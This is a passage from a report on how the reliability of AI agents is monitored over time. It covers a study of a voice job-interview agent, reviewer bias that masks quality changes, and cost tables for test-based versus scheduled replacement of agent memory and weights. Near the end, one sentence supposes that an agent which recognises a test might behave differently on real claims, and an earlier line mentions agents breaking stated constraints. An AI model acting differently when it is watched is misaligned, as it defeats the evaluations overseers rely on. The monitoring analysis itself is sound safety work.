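Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their study excludes adversarial attacks and value alignment, so λ for misalignment can't be estimated from it. However, they also measured the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a stated constraint, which would be a useful starting point for that estimate.

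### How long an evaluation stays current

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, working paper, October 2026) turns a measured rate of change into a time limit, though the limit applies to an evaluation of the agent and not to the agent itself. The agent conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 on nine aspects of quality, including response delay, pacing and the structure of the conversation.

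Zhang and Esposito treat the agent's quality as something that moves unpredictably between evaluations. If P is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation and v is the variance added each week, the uncertainty reaches a size Δ after

s = (Δ² − P)/v weeks.

They set Δ at 0.20 standard deviations, the change in quality around the agent's biggest update. The typical unexplained movement in a week was 0.086 standard deviations, so v is about 0.0074. If P were zero, the limit would be 0.04/0.0074, or 5.4 weeks. The uncertainty already present lowers it to about five weeks. After that, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks across the 95% interval for the rate of movement.

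The study didn't measure misalignment. The agent's quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, so the agent didn't wear out. Most of the change came in a few steps, including one in late May that no logged update explains. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for that step and the three logged updates, they estimated zero drift in the remaining weeks.

They couldn't identify what caused the movement. Someone might have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier might have changed the model without changing its name. The mix of people being interviewed might also have changed, in which case replacing the agent would not have helped.

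The study also shows that a change in measurement can easily hide a change in an agent. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened even though the agent was improving. If the agent's quality had been steady, the same change of reviewers could have looked like ageing. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch so the company can measure the difference between them.

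The biggest update suggests why R may not be zero. Around that update, overall quality rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update may have introduced a new fault while fixing old ones, although a defect in the recording system could also explain some of the failures.

### Replacing on a sign of wear

Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluating an agent does not reduce losses from unreliability if the operator has fixed the repair schedule in advance. If a company wipes its agent's memory every 32 days regardless of what its audits find, it therefore gains nothing from the audits unless it uses them to revise the schedule.

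The alternative is to base replacement on the audit's findings. ReliaSoft's *Life Data Analysis Reference* describes inspections that detect an oncoming failure so the owner can replace the part first. Barroeta calls this predictive maintenance and considers it a cost-effective alternative for equipment whose condition the owner can monitor.

The table compares the two approaches for the memory example, with a test that costs 0.1. The test detects existing faults, so it limits how long they last but doesn't prevent them.

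| Policy | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Replace every 32 days without testing | 0.51 |
| Test every 4.5 days and replace only faulty memories | 0.05 |
| The same, but 5% of tests on sound memories give a false alarm (best interval about 8 days) | 0.10 |
| Tests can reveal only half of all faults: test every 6 days and replace every 45 days | 0.37 |
| Tests can reveal only half of all faults: test, with no scheduled replacement | Rises towards 10 |

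If the test can reveal every fault, it cuts the cost by about 90%, partly because it also catches replacements that were faulty from the start. Most of this benefit disappears if half the faults are invisible to the test. In that case, scheduled replacement is worth keeping as a backstop, but with a longer interval.

False alarms are too expensive for the weights, though not for the memory, because each unnecessary replacement of the weights costs 400. If the company tested the weights every eight days, a 5% false alarm rate would cost about 2.5 per day, several times as much as replacing them every 5.5 years. After an alarm about the weights, the company should therefore run further tests before replacing anything.

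A sign that appears before the fault would be even better. In AgingBench, for example, checking the summary's length could have given a warning before the summary lost the user's favourite cosmetics brand. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the warning period. If the sign appears ten days before the fault, checking every 20 days will catch it in time in only about half of cases.

Misalignment has no established warning sign of this kind. A model's distance from its default character is one candidate, but it correlated only moderately with harmful answers, and measuring it requires access to the model's activations. A company could also track how often its agent asks for approval on a fixed set of test claims, although an agent that recognised the test might behave differently on real claims.

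A narrow test can miss a problem that is obvious to a person. While engineers were working on a test version of the interview agent, one reviewer's average overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but scores on the technical checklist barely moved because the checklist didn't cover the problem. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend keeping a question about the reviewer's overall impression on the form.
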